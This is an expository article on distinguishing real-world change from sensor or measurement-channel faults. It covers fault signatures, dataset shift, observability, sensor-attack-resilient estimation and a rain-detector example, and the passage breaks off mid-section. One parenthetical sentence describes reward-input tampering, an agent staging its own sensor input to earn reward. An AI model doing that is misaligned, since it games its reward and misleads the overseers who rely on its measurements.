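# Distinguishing changes in the world from changes in one's own sensing apparatus

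## A changed reading and its two explanations

A thermometer on an office wall reads 20 degrees in the morning and 23 in the afternoon. The room may have warmed by three degrees. Or the room's temperature may not have changed, and the thermometer's readings may have gradually moved away from the true value, which engineers call drift. The display shows 23 in both cases, so the number alone is not enough to determine which happened.

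Any system that learns about its surroundings through instruments has this problem, from a robot with a camera to a hospital program that reads scans. Engineers study it as fault detection and isolation, which means noticing that a machine has gone wrong and finding the part responsible. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called dataset shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from. The two fields use different terms, but one small model describes both problems.

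### The world, the channel and the reading

Let S stand for the world state, meaning the facts that the sensor is there to report: in this case, the room's true temperature. Let O stand for the reading, the value that the system receives. Everything between the two is the observation channel, and the relation is

O = f(S; θ)

where θ describes the channel's condition. For a thermometer, f could be as simple as O = aS + b, where a is the gain and b the offset. A sound instrument has a = 1 and b = 0. A reading of 23 then fits a room at 23 degrees with a sound thermometer. It fits a room at 20 degrees with an offset of 3 just as well, or a room at 20 degrees with a gain of 1.15. There is one equation and there are three unknowns. Waiting for more readings doesn't help by itself, because if the offset stays at 3, every later reading also fits a sound thermometer in a room three degrees warmer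 than the real one.

The pattern of readings over time helps a little in deciding between the two explanations. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensor faults in smart homes, distinguishes spikes, unusually noisy stretches, "stuck-at" faults (a value that stays constant for longer than it should) and gradual drift. A thermometer that shows exactly 23.0 for a week is probably stuck, since the temperature of a real room fluctuates. Drift is harder to identify, because a slowly warming room also produces a slow rise.

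The channel includes the sensor's mounting, calibration and units, as well as the code that parses the signal and computes features from it. Someone may have moved the thermometer to a spot above the radiator. If a programmer switches the logged figure from the hourly mean to the hourly maximum, it can go from 20 to 23 with no change in the room or the device. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples from autonomous machines, including a worn mounting that lets a sensor vibrate and a software module that assumes Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. People can be part of the channel too. The Glasgow coma scale is a score of consciousness that a clinician assigns, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that the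 same patient's score can vary depending on who assigns it.

### Where the world ends and the sensor begins

The equation does not fix what belongs to S and what belongs to θ. The task does that, and a camera shows how.

When a camera turns left, its whole image changes. If a robot is scanning a room and tracks which way its camera points, the new image is a correct reading of a different part of the room. But the same turn ruins the count for a fixed camera that counts cars on one road, and the operator is right to treat it as a fault in the mounting.

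Fog is harder to classify. Condensation on the lens looks like a channel fault and fog in the air looks like weather, but the two can produce much the same image. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) write the image as X = m_E(L), where L is the underlying scene and m_E is a mapping that depends on the environment E. This is O = f(S; θ) in different notation. They include lighting and weather in E, which makes them changes of measurement for a self-driving car. Hodge and colleagues class rain and fog as changes in the environment, separate from hardware and software faults. Each classification suits some purpose. For a program that recognises pedestrians, fog obstructs the camera's view of them, whereas a program that chooses a safe speed must take fog into account as a road condition.

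Now hold a photograph of an empty room in front of a security camera. The lens, the chip and the software all work perfectly, and the image is a faithful record of the light that arrived. If S means "what is directly before the lens", the reading is correct. If S means "who is in the room", which is what the guard wants to know, the channel has failed, and no inspection of the camera's electronics will find the failure. (An agent that puts up such a picture itself, because its reward depends on the image, commits what researchers call reward-input tampering.)

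So the question "world or sensor?" has no answer until somebody has written down what the sensor is for.

### What each mistake costs

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the world has changed, the system needs to behave differently, or its model needs retraining on new data. A faulty sensor needs to be repaired or recalibrated, or ignored until someone can fix it. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees whose thermometer reads three degrees too high will hold the room at 17, even though it responds correctly to every reading.

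This kind of error has harmed people with diabetes on a large scale. Abbott Diabetes Care found that some of its wearable glucose sensors gave readings below the true level. A wearer who believes a false low reading may eat carbohydrates or skip insulin when their glucose is actually normal or high. According to the US regulator FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by January 7, 2026, which does not mean that the sensors caused every one. Patients were advised to use a separate blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms.

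The opposite mistake contributed to the blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Before leaving the well, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, in which they reduced the pressure inside and watched whether it rose again. It did. *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, in Oil & Gas Journal, summarises the presidential commission's finding that the pressure data showed fluids flowing from the rock into the well. The leaders at the well accepted a harmless explanation for the pressure and carried on. A real fault in one measuring channel may have made that explanation easier to accept. The commission noted that material left from the cement job may have clogged the kill line, a second pipe into the well, and a blocked pipe can show no pressure even when the pressure in the well is high.

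### Classes of dataset shift

Machine-learning researchers have standard names for changes in data, based on which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) has changed. X is a model's inputs and Y is the label it should predict.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the relation of label to input, stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) illustrates it with a patchy opacity on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.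 Eastwood and colleagues use the term "measurement shift" for a change in the data caused by a change in the measuring system, such as the use of a different hospital's scanner.

Measurement shift is the odd one out in that list, because it names a cause. The other names describe distributions, and a distribution can move for more than one reason. The distribution of readings is

P(O) = Σ P(O | S; θ) P(S), summed over the possible states S,

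so a change in P(S), the world, and a change in θ, the channel, both alter P(O), and they can alter it identically. A month of temperatures three degrees higher and a month with an offset of three degrees give the same histogram.

The literature accordingly puts both kinds of change in one category. Dombrowski and colleagues list new scanners and changing patient populations as causes of covariate shift, as does *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a paper on when to intervene in a deployed model, builds its test cases of "covariate drift" from blur and noise, which imitate a bad camera, and from changed backgrounds, which imitate a changed scene. Butler and colleagues, however, use different imaging equipment as their example of another class of shift, in which P(Y) stays the same and P(X|Y) changes.

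Part of the disagreement is due to how the labels are produced. Suppose an office worker notes each hour whether the room is too warm. If she judges by how she feels, her notes can separate the two explanations, because a reading of 23 still goes with "too warm" if the room has warmed, but not if the thermometer has drifted, in which case P(Y|O) has changed. If she judges by the display, she writes "too warm" at 23 in both cases, so her notes can't separate them. Medical labels differ in the same way. A biopsy result does not depend on the scanner, but a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the scan does. Calling a new scanner a covariate shift is therefore safe only for labels made from the scan.

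Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, proposed sorting shifts by cause instead. They add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of it. Z corresponds to S here. Their five types of shift have different remedies.

| Type of shift | What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
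| Population | P(Z), the mix of anatomies | Ages, diets | The old model carries over; reweighting helps if it is too simple |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | Balance of sick and healthy patients | Reweight cases by label frequency |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), how the disease shows in the body | Different physical signs of one disease | None without strong assumptions |
| Annotation | P(Y given X), how people label an image | Grading policy, experience | Recalibrate the labels or redo some of them |
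| Acquisition | P(X given Z), how anatomy becomes an image | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Align the images and normalise their intensities |

Population, prevalence and manifestation shifts are changes in the world. Acquisition shift is a change in the sensing channel, and annotation shift is a change in the channel that delivers the labels.

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste effort or do damage. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input data differ and try importance weighting, which retrains a model with extra weight on old cases that resemble the new ones. It barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient. The right fix was to calibrate the measurements. In the thermometer's case, importance weighting would give extra weight to past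 days with a reading of 23, when the room really was warm.

A change in the world can also be mistaken for a change in the sensor. Eastwood and colleagues store histograms of a model's internal features on the original data. To repair the model after a measurement shift, they adjust the layers that extract features until the new data give matching histograms, leaving the final classifier fixed. This is sensible when only the camera has changed. But if the disease has become more common, the histograms should differ, and forcing them to match would tend to hide the increase. Eastwood and colleagues restrict the method to measurement shift, so users need to know beforehand that the change came from the measurement.

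### Detecting a change and attributing it

Detection means establishing that something has changed, and attribution means establishing what changed, which here is either the world or the channel. Much confusion comes from treating methods that only detect a change as if they also attributed it.

Most detectors work with a residual, the difference between a reading and the value that a model predicts for it. If the model predicts 20 degrees with a standard error of 0.5 and the reading is 23, the residual is 3. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual test, which works for one sensor or many. For a single thermometer, the test squares the residual and divides by its expected variance, which here gives 9 / 0.25 = 36. If the model were correct, the result would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. Something has changed, but a warmer room and a drifted thermometer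 could both produce this result. In one of the book's examples, a storm makes a camera fail the test intermittently while the radar keeps passing, and the comparison with the radar points to the camera.

*A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) predicts each sensor's reading in an industrial plant from related sensors and flags any large deviation as a potential fault. A single bad sensor also spoils the predictions for its neighbours, so several may look faulty at once, and a further stage compares the pattern of flags to find the faulty one. Even that stage assumes the fault is in the instruments. If the turbine itself is malfunctioning, the method can flag a correct speed reading as an error. The paper acknowledges this case and leaves it to another level of reasoning. *On a Uniform Causality Model for Industrial Automation* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, checking the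 components that causally affect the odd reading and suspecting the sensor if everything else is working normally.

Treating every surprising reading as a fault can discard the events the sensors were installed to record. Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, tested common fault detectors on 2007 data from soil sensors around turtle nests in Maryland. Simple detectors look for jumps, and rain makes soil moisture jump. A detector that predicted each sensor's readings from its neighbours' did no better. It marked 46.3% of the soil-moisture measurements taken during rain as faults and missed half of the artificial faults the researchers had planted. Soil varies from place to place, so working sensors a short distance apart responded to the same rain by different amounts. Loosening the simpler detectors' thresholds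 to avoid flagging rain made them miss most of the planted faults.

Three ideas recur in attempts to do better. The first is redundancy, which means having more than one way to estimate the same quantity, through extra sensors or through a model that predicts one reading from others. Control theorists have worked out when such a model can distinguish a fault from a change of state. With two thermometers in one room, O₁ = S + b₁ and O₂ = S + b₂, so the difference O₁ − O₂ = b₁ − b₂ does not depend on the room's temperature, S, and a change in it must come from a measurement channel.

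A common-mode fault shifts several channels together, so they still agree. If a bad power supply adds three degrees to both thermometers' readings, their difference stays the same, and they read exactly as they would in a room three degrees warmer.

An anchor is a sensor, label, test object or relation that we assume has not changed and use to check the rest. If we assume b₂ = 0, we can solve the two equations for S and b₁, but both answers will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

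The early satellite record of Antarctic ozone includes a false lead of this kind. According to the climate-science site RealClimate (2017), the team processing the satellite data noticed in October 1983 a large increase in the number of values low enough for quality control to flag. They first suspected the sensor and compared its values with the only Antarctic ground measurements publicly available in real time, from the South Pole. Those were about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, and they cast doubt on the satellite's low values. But the satellite's values for the rest of the world looked normal, which is odd for a broken instrument. The satellite was correctly measuring the ozone hole.

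## What theory says when the system's dynamics are known

Nobody can detect a thermometer's offset without knowing something about how the room's temperature should behave. Engineers often have this kind of knowledge. For example, they know that a warm object cools at a predictable rate and that water entering an intact pipe comes out at the other end. Equations describing such behavior relate the readings of different sensors, and the readings of one sensor at different times. A sensor fault usually makes the readings violate different equations than a machine fault does, which can be enough to tell which of the two changed.

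### Fault signatures

To find the source of a change as well as detect it, engineers compute several residuals from different sensors and equations. A fault disturbs only the residuals that depend on the faulty part, so different faults can produce different patterns. Engineers list these patterns in a table called a fault signature matrix.

Torres (2014), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines*, worked out such a table for a pipe with a flow meter and a pressure measurement at each end. The simplest residual, r₁, is the inlet flow minus the outlet flow. The residual r₂ compares the pressure drop along the pipe with the friction expected at the inlet flow, and r₃ does the same with the outlet flow. The last two come from a model that divides the pipe into halves, with r₄ leaving out the outlet pressure and r₅ the inlet pressure. A dot marks a residual that the fault moves away from zero.

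| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Inlet flow meter | ● | ● | | ● | ● |
| Outlet flow meter | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Pump or inlet pressure | | ● | ● | ● | |
| Outlet pressure | | ● | ● | | ● |

A leak and a faulty inlet meter both disturb r₁, but the leak also disturbs r₃, which does not depend on the inlet meter. Without r₄ and r₅, the bottom two rows of the table would be identical. On a 200-metre experimental pipeline, Torres opened a valve to imitate a leak and altered the recorded data to imitate faults in the inlet meter and the inlet pressure. The residuals matched the pattern in the table.

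The table works only for one fault at a time. If both flow meters go wrong by different amounts, every residual changes, as it would for a leak. The pump row is ambiguous even for a single fault, because Torres uses the same term in the equations for a pump fault and for a faulty pressure gauge at the pump. No further residual built from those equations could separate this change in the world from the change in the sensor.

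Every residual also has to react when it should. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, simulated a leak in one of two connected water tanks, using residuals computed by neural networks trained on fault-free data. Two residuals reacted, which narrowed the cause to the tank itself or its outflow sensor. A reaction from a third residual would have ruled out the sensor, but that residual barely changed, probably because its neural network was not accurate enough.

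### Faults with the same signature

When two faults have the same signature, engineers can detect them but not tell them apart ("detectable but not isolable"). An example is a battery cell with one current sensor and one voltage sensor.

The voltage at the cell's terminals is V = V_oc − R·I, where I is the current drawn, R is the internal resistance and V_oc is the voltage the cell would have with nothing connected, which depends on how much charge is left. From the current readings a computer can keep track of the charge and predict the voltage, then compare the prediction with the voltage sensor. Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni (2020), in *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation*, write the resulting residual as

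r = f_V + R·f_I

where f_V and f_I are the errors of the voltage and current sensors. Suppose R is 0.05 ohms. A voltage sensor that reads 0.1 volts too high gives r = 0.1, and so does a current sensor that reads 2 amperes too high.

The formula omits a slower effect. Errors in measured current also accumulate in the running estimate of charge, so a constant sensor error should make the residual change gradually. That would help separate the two only if the voltage sensor could not drift in the same way.

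A short circuit inside the cell also disturbs this residual. So with these two sensors, a harmless sensor error can look the same as a fault that may lead to thermal runaway, in which a battery's own heat makes it even hotter.

Cheng and colleagues count equations to explain which faults can be told apart. Their model of one cell has four equations and five unknowns, and each sensor adds an equation. With one sensor, there are as many equations as unknowns, which is enough to calculate every unknown but leaves no equation for checking the results. A second sensor provides one extra equation, which gives one residual. Adding a third sensor, for temperature, makes it possible to tell the internal short and the three sensor faults apart.

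Sensor placement also matters. In an external short circuit, some of the cell's current bypasses the load, so the cell current equals the load current plus the short-circuit current. If the cell delivers 10 amperes and the load sensor shows 8, then either 2 amperes are leaking through a short or the load sensor reads 2 amperes too low. Cheng and colleagues found that these two faults can't be distinguished even with four sensors, measuring cell current, voltage, temperature and load current. Replacing the temperature sensor with a second load-current sensor makes every fault in the model isolable.

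### Finding a constant bias from the way readings change

Knowledge of how a system changes over time can sometimes take the place of an extra sensor. Suppose that a room is x degrees warmer than the air outside and the heating is off. Each hour the room loses a tenth of that excess:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)

A thermometer shows the excess with a constant bias b, so its reading is y = x + b. It reads 23, and an hour later it reads 21. Then

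x + b = 23
0.9x + b = 21

and subtracting gives 0.1x = 2. The excess was 20 degrees at the start, and the thermometer reads 3 too high. The bias shows up because the warmth decays and the bias does not. In control theory the hidden quantities x and b are called observable, meaning that the readings over time determine them.

The result depends on the 0.9 in the cooling equation. If the room keeps 92% of its excess each hour, the same two readings give x = 25 and b = −2, so the thermometer reads too low instead of too high. A third reading probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because it should be 19.2 at the first rate and 19.16 at the second, a difference that few thermometers could show.

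Now suppose the room is perfectly insulated, so x(t+1) = x(t), and the thermometer shows 23 every hour. The excess could be 20 with a bias of 3, or 23 with no bias, and more readings can't show which is right because each gives only the same sum. Control engineers use the term "integrating mode" for a quantity that keeps its value unless something changes it, such as this excess or the level in a closed tank. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates a constant error on each output, and it has to exclude systems with integrating modes because of this ambiguity.

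A third possibility is that the room cools as before but may contain an unknown constant source of heat, d:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + d

There are now three unknowns, and one thermometer can't separate the heat source from the bias no matter how long it runs. To see why, take any explanation that fits the readings and add 10 to x, 1 to d and −10 to b. The extra 10 degrees never decay, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and the bias cancels them in every reading. Two of the explanations for the same data are:

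| | Heat source off, thermometer 3 too high | Heat source d = 1, thermometer 7 too low |
|---|---|---|
| True excess in successive hours | 20, 18, 16.2 | 30, 28, 26.2 |
| Readings | 23, 21, 19.2 | 23, 21, 19.2 |

Pannocchia, Gabiccini and Artoni, in *Offset-free MPC explained*, give a condition that covers all three rooms. Collect the unknown constants in a vector c, and write the system as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bc with readings y(t) = Cx(t) + Dc. If x would be observable without the constants, then x and c are observable together exactly when the equations

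Ax + Bc = x and Cx + Dc = 0

have no solution except x = 0 and c = 0. Any other solution is a combination that persists unchanged and contributes nothing to the readings, like the 10, 1 and −10 above. (The paper states this as a requirement on the rank of a matrix.) It follows that there can't be more unknown constants than measured outputs.

A second thermometer with its own unknown bias therefore doesn't solve the problem of the heat source, because there are then three unknown constants and only two outputs. A second thermometer that is known to be accurate would solve it, as would a meter on the heater.

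### Sensors that can be wrong in any way

The calculation for the cooling room works only if the thermometer's bias is constant. If the bias can change in any way over time, a single thermometer is useless, because any history of room temperatures could produce any sequence of readings. Security researchers have to plan for this case, since an attacker who controls a sensor can make it report anything. They therefore assume a limit on how many sensors are corrupted, but not on what those sensors report.

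Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, model a linear system without noise, x(t+1) = Ax(t), with readings y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t). The entries of a(t) are zero for working sensors and arbitrary for up to s corrupted ones. The set of corrupted sensors is unknown but stays the same over time. Shoukry and Tabuada proved that the readings determine the state exactly if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors, a property called 2s-sparse observability.

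The proof shows why the number is 2s when only s sensors are faulty by constructing two worlds that no observer can tell apart. If the condition fails, there are 2s sensors whose removal leaves the others unable to distinguish some state x from a different state x′. The proof divides these sensors into two groups of s, G and H. In one world the true state is x, and the faulty sensors in G report what they would show if it were x′. In the other world the true state is x′, and the faulty sensors in H report what they would show if it were x.

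| Sensors | True state x, G faulty | True state x′, H faulty |
|---|---|---|
| G | Values for x′ (false) | Values for x′ (true) |
| H | Values for x (true) | Values for x (false) |
| All others | The same for x and x′ | The same for x and x′ |

Each world has only s faulty sensors, and every reading at every time is identical in both. No algorithm could do better than guess.

Conversely, suppose that two explanations fit the same readings and each involves at most s faulty sensors. Together they involve at most 2s, so at least p − 2s of the p sensors are sound under both. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state, and therefore the same false readings.

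One consequence is that recovery is impossible when half or more of the sensors may be corrupted, because removing 2s sensors then leaves none.

If two thermometers in a room show 20 and 23, and at most one is faulty, the room may be at either temperature. The disagreement reveals a fault but not which thermometer has it. In general, detecting up to s corrupted sensors takes less redundancy than correcting for them. Detection requires the system to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors, while correction requires this for any 2s. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects this to error-correcting codes, where detecting an error also takes less redundancy than correcting it. With only one thermometer, even detection fails. The Boeing 737 MAX's original flight-control software had the same weakness because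 it acted on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

If three thermometers in a room show 20, 20 and 23 degrees, the theorem applies because any one of them would still measure the room's temperature if the other two were removed. If only one is faulty, the room must be at 20 degrees, which is the answer ordinary majority voting gives.

But suppose that two of the three thermometers drift together. The room is at 20 degrees and they show 23, 23 and 20. The vote gives 23 and identifies the only sound thermometer as faulty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires at least five thermometers when two are faulty. But the readings can't reveal that the single-fault assumption has failed, because a room at 23 degrees with one thermometer reading too low would produce exactly the same ones. Adding more thermometers won't fix this if a common-mode fault can corrupt them all.

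The condition also depends on what the sensors measure, not only on how many there are. For example, a train moving at constant speed might have two position sensors and three speed sensors, with at most one of the five faulty. The condition fails because the speed sensors can't locate the train once both position sensors are removed. If the two position sensors differ by a constant 100 metres, the speed readings are consistent with both, so they can't show which is right.

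*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to systems in which an attacker also controls some of the inputs, such as a heater. The requirement is stricter. After any 2s sensors are removed, the rest must determine the state even when up to 2r inputs are completely unknown, where r is the number of inputs that may be corrupted. Three thermometers in the heated room meet this requirement when at most one is faulty. Each sound thermometer shows the temperature directly, so the vote gives the room's temperature whatever the heater does, and the heat can then be calculated from the changes in temperature.

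Checking these conditions can take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors of which three may be faulty, there are 38,760 ways to choose the six to remove. Finding the faulty sensors also requires a search through combinations. A popular shortcut replaces this search with an easier optimisation problem, but in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) found cases in which it gave wrong answers. Their method uses a logic solver to speed up the search without losing the guarantee.

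### What noise changes

Because real readings contain random error, a quantity can be observable in theory but almost impossible to estimate in practice. In the cooling room, the formula for the bias is b = 10y(1) − 9y(0), where y(0) is the first reading and y(1) is the reading an hour later. An error of 0.1 degrees in the later reading therefore shifts the calculated bias by a whole degree. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the calculated bias has a standard deviation of about 1.3 degrees. Waiting longer between readings makes the estimate much more precise. After 20 hours, only 12% of the warmth is left, and the bias calculated from the first reading and one taken then has a standard deviation of about 0.11 degrees, provided that the bias has stayed constant throughout.

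The wait is longer if the room cools more slowly. A room that loses 0.1% of its excess heat per hour is observable by the definition, but for a day or two it behaves much like the perfectly insulated room.

Noise also makes the simple vote unreliable, because the vote relies on the two sound thermometers agreeing exactly so that the faulty one stands out. Noisy thermometers always disagree a little, so a difference between two of them no longer proves that one is faulty. Mishra and colleagues replace the vote with a search for a group of sensors that are consistent with one another over a long enough period. For each group, they compute an estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's predictions with noisy readings, and check whether the group's readings scatter around that estimate by the amount the noise should cause.

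This test is designed to detect corruption that makes the state estimate noticeably worse than it would be without an attack, so it may miss an attacker who adds only a tiny error. That is acceptable for an operator who wants to know the temperature, but less so for one who wants to know whether somebody has broken in.

Mishra and colleagues also proved a limit on accuracy. An attacker can make k of the p sensors useless by setting their readings to zero. Even someone who knew which sensors those were could use only the rest, so in the worst case no method can be more accurate than a Kalman filter that uses the least informative set of p − k sound sensors. Their method achieves that limit given enough data.

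### Nonlinear systems

The theorems so far apply to linear systems, in which effects add up in fixed proportions. Most machines are not linear, and whether two faults can be told apart may depend on what the machine is doing at the time.

*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear filter to estimate the size of a fault in a nonlinear process. These conditions are stricter than those for detecting the fault, and the engineer must know in advance what form the fault takes, such as a sudden step or a steady drift.

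Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two possible faults, a drifting sensor for the concentration of an ingredient and a sudden change in the temperature of the incoming coolant. The speed of the reaction is uncertain, but each unit of the ingredient that reacts releases a fixed amount of heat. Their filter for the sensor fault therefore combines concentration and temperature so that the reaction speed cancels out. The filter for the coolant fault uses only the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket, so errors in the concentration sensor don't affect it.

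The separation depends on two thermometers that the model assumes are fault-free. If the one in the cooling jacket drifted, the second filter would report a coolant fault. The simple filter that Venkateswaran and Kravaris chose for the sensor fault is also slow, because the flow rate through the reactor determines how quickly initial errors fade. With their numbers, the time constant is 50 minutes, and the designer can't shorten it.

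Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, studied nonlinear systems in which actuators, such as motors, and sensors can fail at the same time. They represent each fault by the direction in which a small fault would move the outputs and their rates of change. A fault is isolable at a given state exactly when no combination of the other faults moves them in the same direction. Otherwise, no fixed linear combination of the outputs and their rates of change at that moment can respond to this fault and ignore all the others.

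These directions change as the system moves. Imagine a boat with instruments that measure its acceleration to the east and to the north, where the only possible faults are a loss of engine power and an error in the eastward instrument. While the boat points east, either fault changes only the eastward reading, so they look the same. When the boat points north-east, a loss of power lowers both readings, while an instrument error still changes only the eastward one. The crew could therefore find out which fault they had by turning. Taheri and colleagues make the general point that a fault may be isolable at some moments and not at others.

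The condition compares a fault only with other faults, along a path of states that the analysis takes as given. It does not rule out an unknown state that imitates the fault, which limits its use for separating changes in the world from changes in the channel. In the heated room with one thermometer, a heat source first affects how fast the reading changes, while a bias affects the reading itself. The two therefore have different directions and pass the test. But the 10, 1 and −10 combination shows that nobody can separate them without already knowing the true temperature.

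Taheri and colleagues also simulated a spacecraft that turns itself with four spinning wheels. In one run, two wheels lost part of their power. The new method and a more conventional one estimated the spacecraft's orientation about equally well, but the new method better estimated how much power each wheel had lost. When they added errors to the roll and pitch sensors, the conventional method also estimated a growing fault in the yaw sensor, which was healthy. A good estimate of the system's state therefore doesn't guarantee that faults will be attributed to the right source.

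### When a wrong attribution costs nothing

For some purposes that doesn't matter. Many factories use model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan its next few actions. Since no model is perfect, a controlled quantity can settle slightly away from its target, leaving a gap called an offset. The usual fix is to add an unknown constant disturbance to the model and have the computer estimate it from the model's prediction errors. The designer has to decide whether the disturbance acts on the plant, like an unknown heat source, or is added to the output, like a bias.

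*A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that designers make this choice without considering the actual disturbance and can still remove the offset.

The heated room shows why this works. Let u be the heating that the controller supplies, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u, and let the target be a reading of 20. According to the model, u = 2 should hold the reading there, but it settles at 23. The cause could be an extra heat source of 0.3 or a thermometer that reads 3 too high. A controller that corrects for the heat source reduces u to 1.7, because the source supplies the other 0.3. A controller that corrects for the thermometer aims for a true excess of 17, which also takes u = 1.7. Because the commands are identical, the reading goes to 20 whichever explanation is correct.

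Two controllers might still take different paths to the final reading. *Achieving State Estimation Equivalence for Misassigned Disturbances in Offset-Free Model Predictive Control* (Rajamani, Rawlings and Qin, 2009) showed that the choice of disturbance model does not affect the controlled system's performance, as long as the designer gives the estimator appropriate covariances. These are numbers that specify how much random variation to expect, and so how strongly the estimator should react to a surprising reading. The paper also provides a way to estimate them from operating data without knowing the true source of the disturbance. Pannocchia and colleagues later showed that a popular alternative, which predicts changes in the plant and contains no explicit disturbance, is equivalent to one particular disturbance model.

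One exception is that adding the disturbance to the output does not work for a plant with an integrating mode, for the same reason that nobody can find the thermometer's bias in the perfectly insulated room.

The equivalence also applies to the thermometer reading, while people usually care about the room's actual temperature. If the extra heat source is real, u = 1.7 brings the excess to the intended 20 degrees. If the thermometer is wrong, the heating was already right, and the correction leaves the room three degrees too cold, just as a simple thermostat using that thermometer would.

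## What theory says when the causes must be learned from data

An engineer who knows how fast a room cools can detect a biased thermometer. Often nobody has an equation for how the system changes, and the operator has to estimate everything from past readings, including how often the sensor is wrong.

Suppose that a detector on a roof reports every hour whether it is raining. It rains in 30% of hours. The detector fires in 90% of wet hours, which is its sensitivity, and in 10% of dry hours, which is its false-alarm rate. The share of all hours in which it fires is therefore

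P(O) = Σ P(O | S) P(S) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The detector then fires 50% of the time for a month. If the detector works as before, the new probability of rain p satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so it now rains in half of all hours. If the weather is the same as before, the new false-alarm rate f satisfies 0.27 + 0.7f = 0.5, so the rate has risen to about 33%. Combinations of the two changes also fit, such as rain in 40% of hours and a false-alarm rate of 23%. The firing rate rules out a change in sensitivity alone, because even a detector that never missed rain would fire only 37% of the time. As with the thermometer, more readings would not help choose among the other explanations.

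A steady firing rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. If the chance of rain rises to 50% while the detector's sensitivity falls to 58%, the detector still fires 34% of the time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which an agent observes "left" 70% of the time both before and after a change. When it observes "left", it is on the left before the change and on the right afterwards.

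*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) proves that no test on a single sensor's readings can do better than chance at telling a sudden shift in the measured quantity from an equal step in the sensor's bias. Outside knowledge can help. If a tank's level can rise by at most 1 centimetre per reading, a jump of 10 centimetres in two readings must come from the sensor. A slow drift stays within such a limit, but a second sensor that measures the rate of change can expose it. In simulations, Klymenko's method correctly attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected from one channel to the instrument. With a rate sensor, which the simulated faults did not affect, it correctly attributed 198 of 213.

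### A second detector or a few checked hours

Suppose the roof has a second rain detector with the same error rates, and the operator knows that it has not changed. Its mistakes are also unrelated to those of the first detector. The two explanations now predict different data:

| | More rain | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First detector fires | 50% | 50% |
| Second detector fires | 50% | 34% |
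| Both fire in the same hour | 41% | 27% |
| Share of the first detector's alarms that are real | 90% | 54% |

The second detector can also separate the two kinds of change when both the probability of rain and the first detector have changed. The second detector's firing rate gives the probability of rain, and the rate at which both detectors fire then gives the first detector's new sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

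The last row shows what the operator could learn by looking out of the window. If nine of ten checked alarms are real, that result is about 20 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. But checking only alarms isn't enough to establish how often it rains. If 54% of them are real, it could still be raining in half of all hours, with a sensitivity of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 46%. The operator therefore needs to check some silent hours too. It would be raining in 46% of silent hours in that case, compared with 6% if only the false-alarm rate had changed.

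### Three detectors with unknown error rates

With three detectors, the operator doesn't need to know any error rates in advance. The main requirement is conditional independence, which means that within the wet hours, and within the dry hours, one detector's mistakes don't help predict another's.

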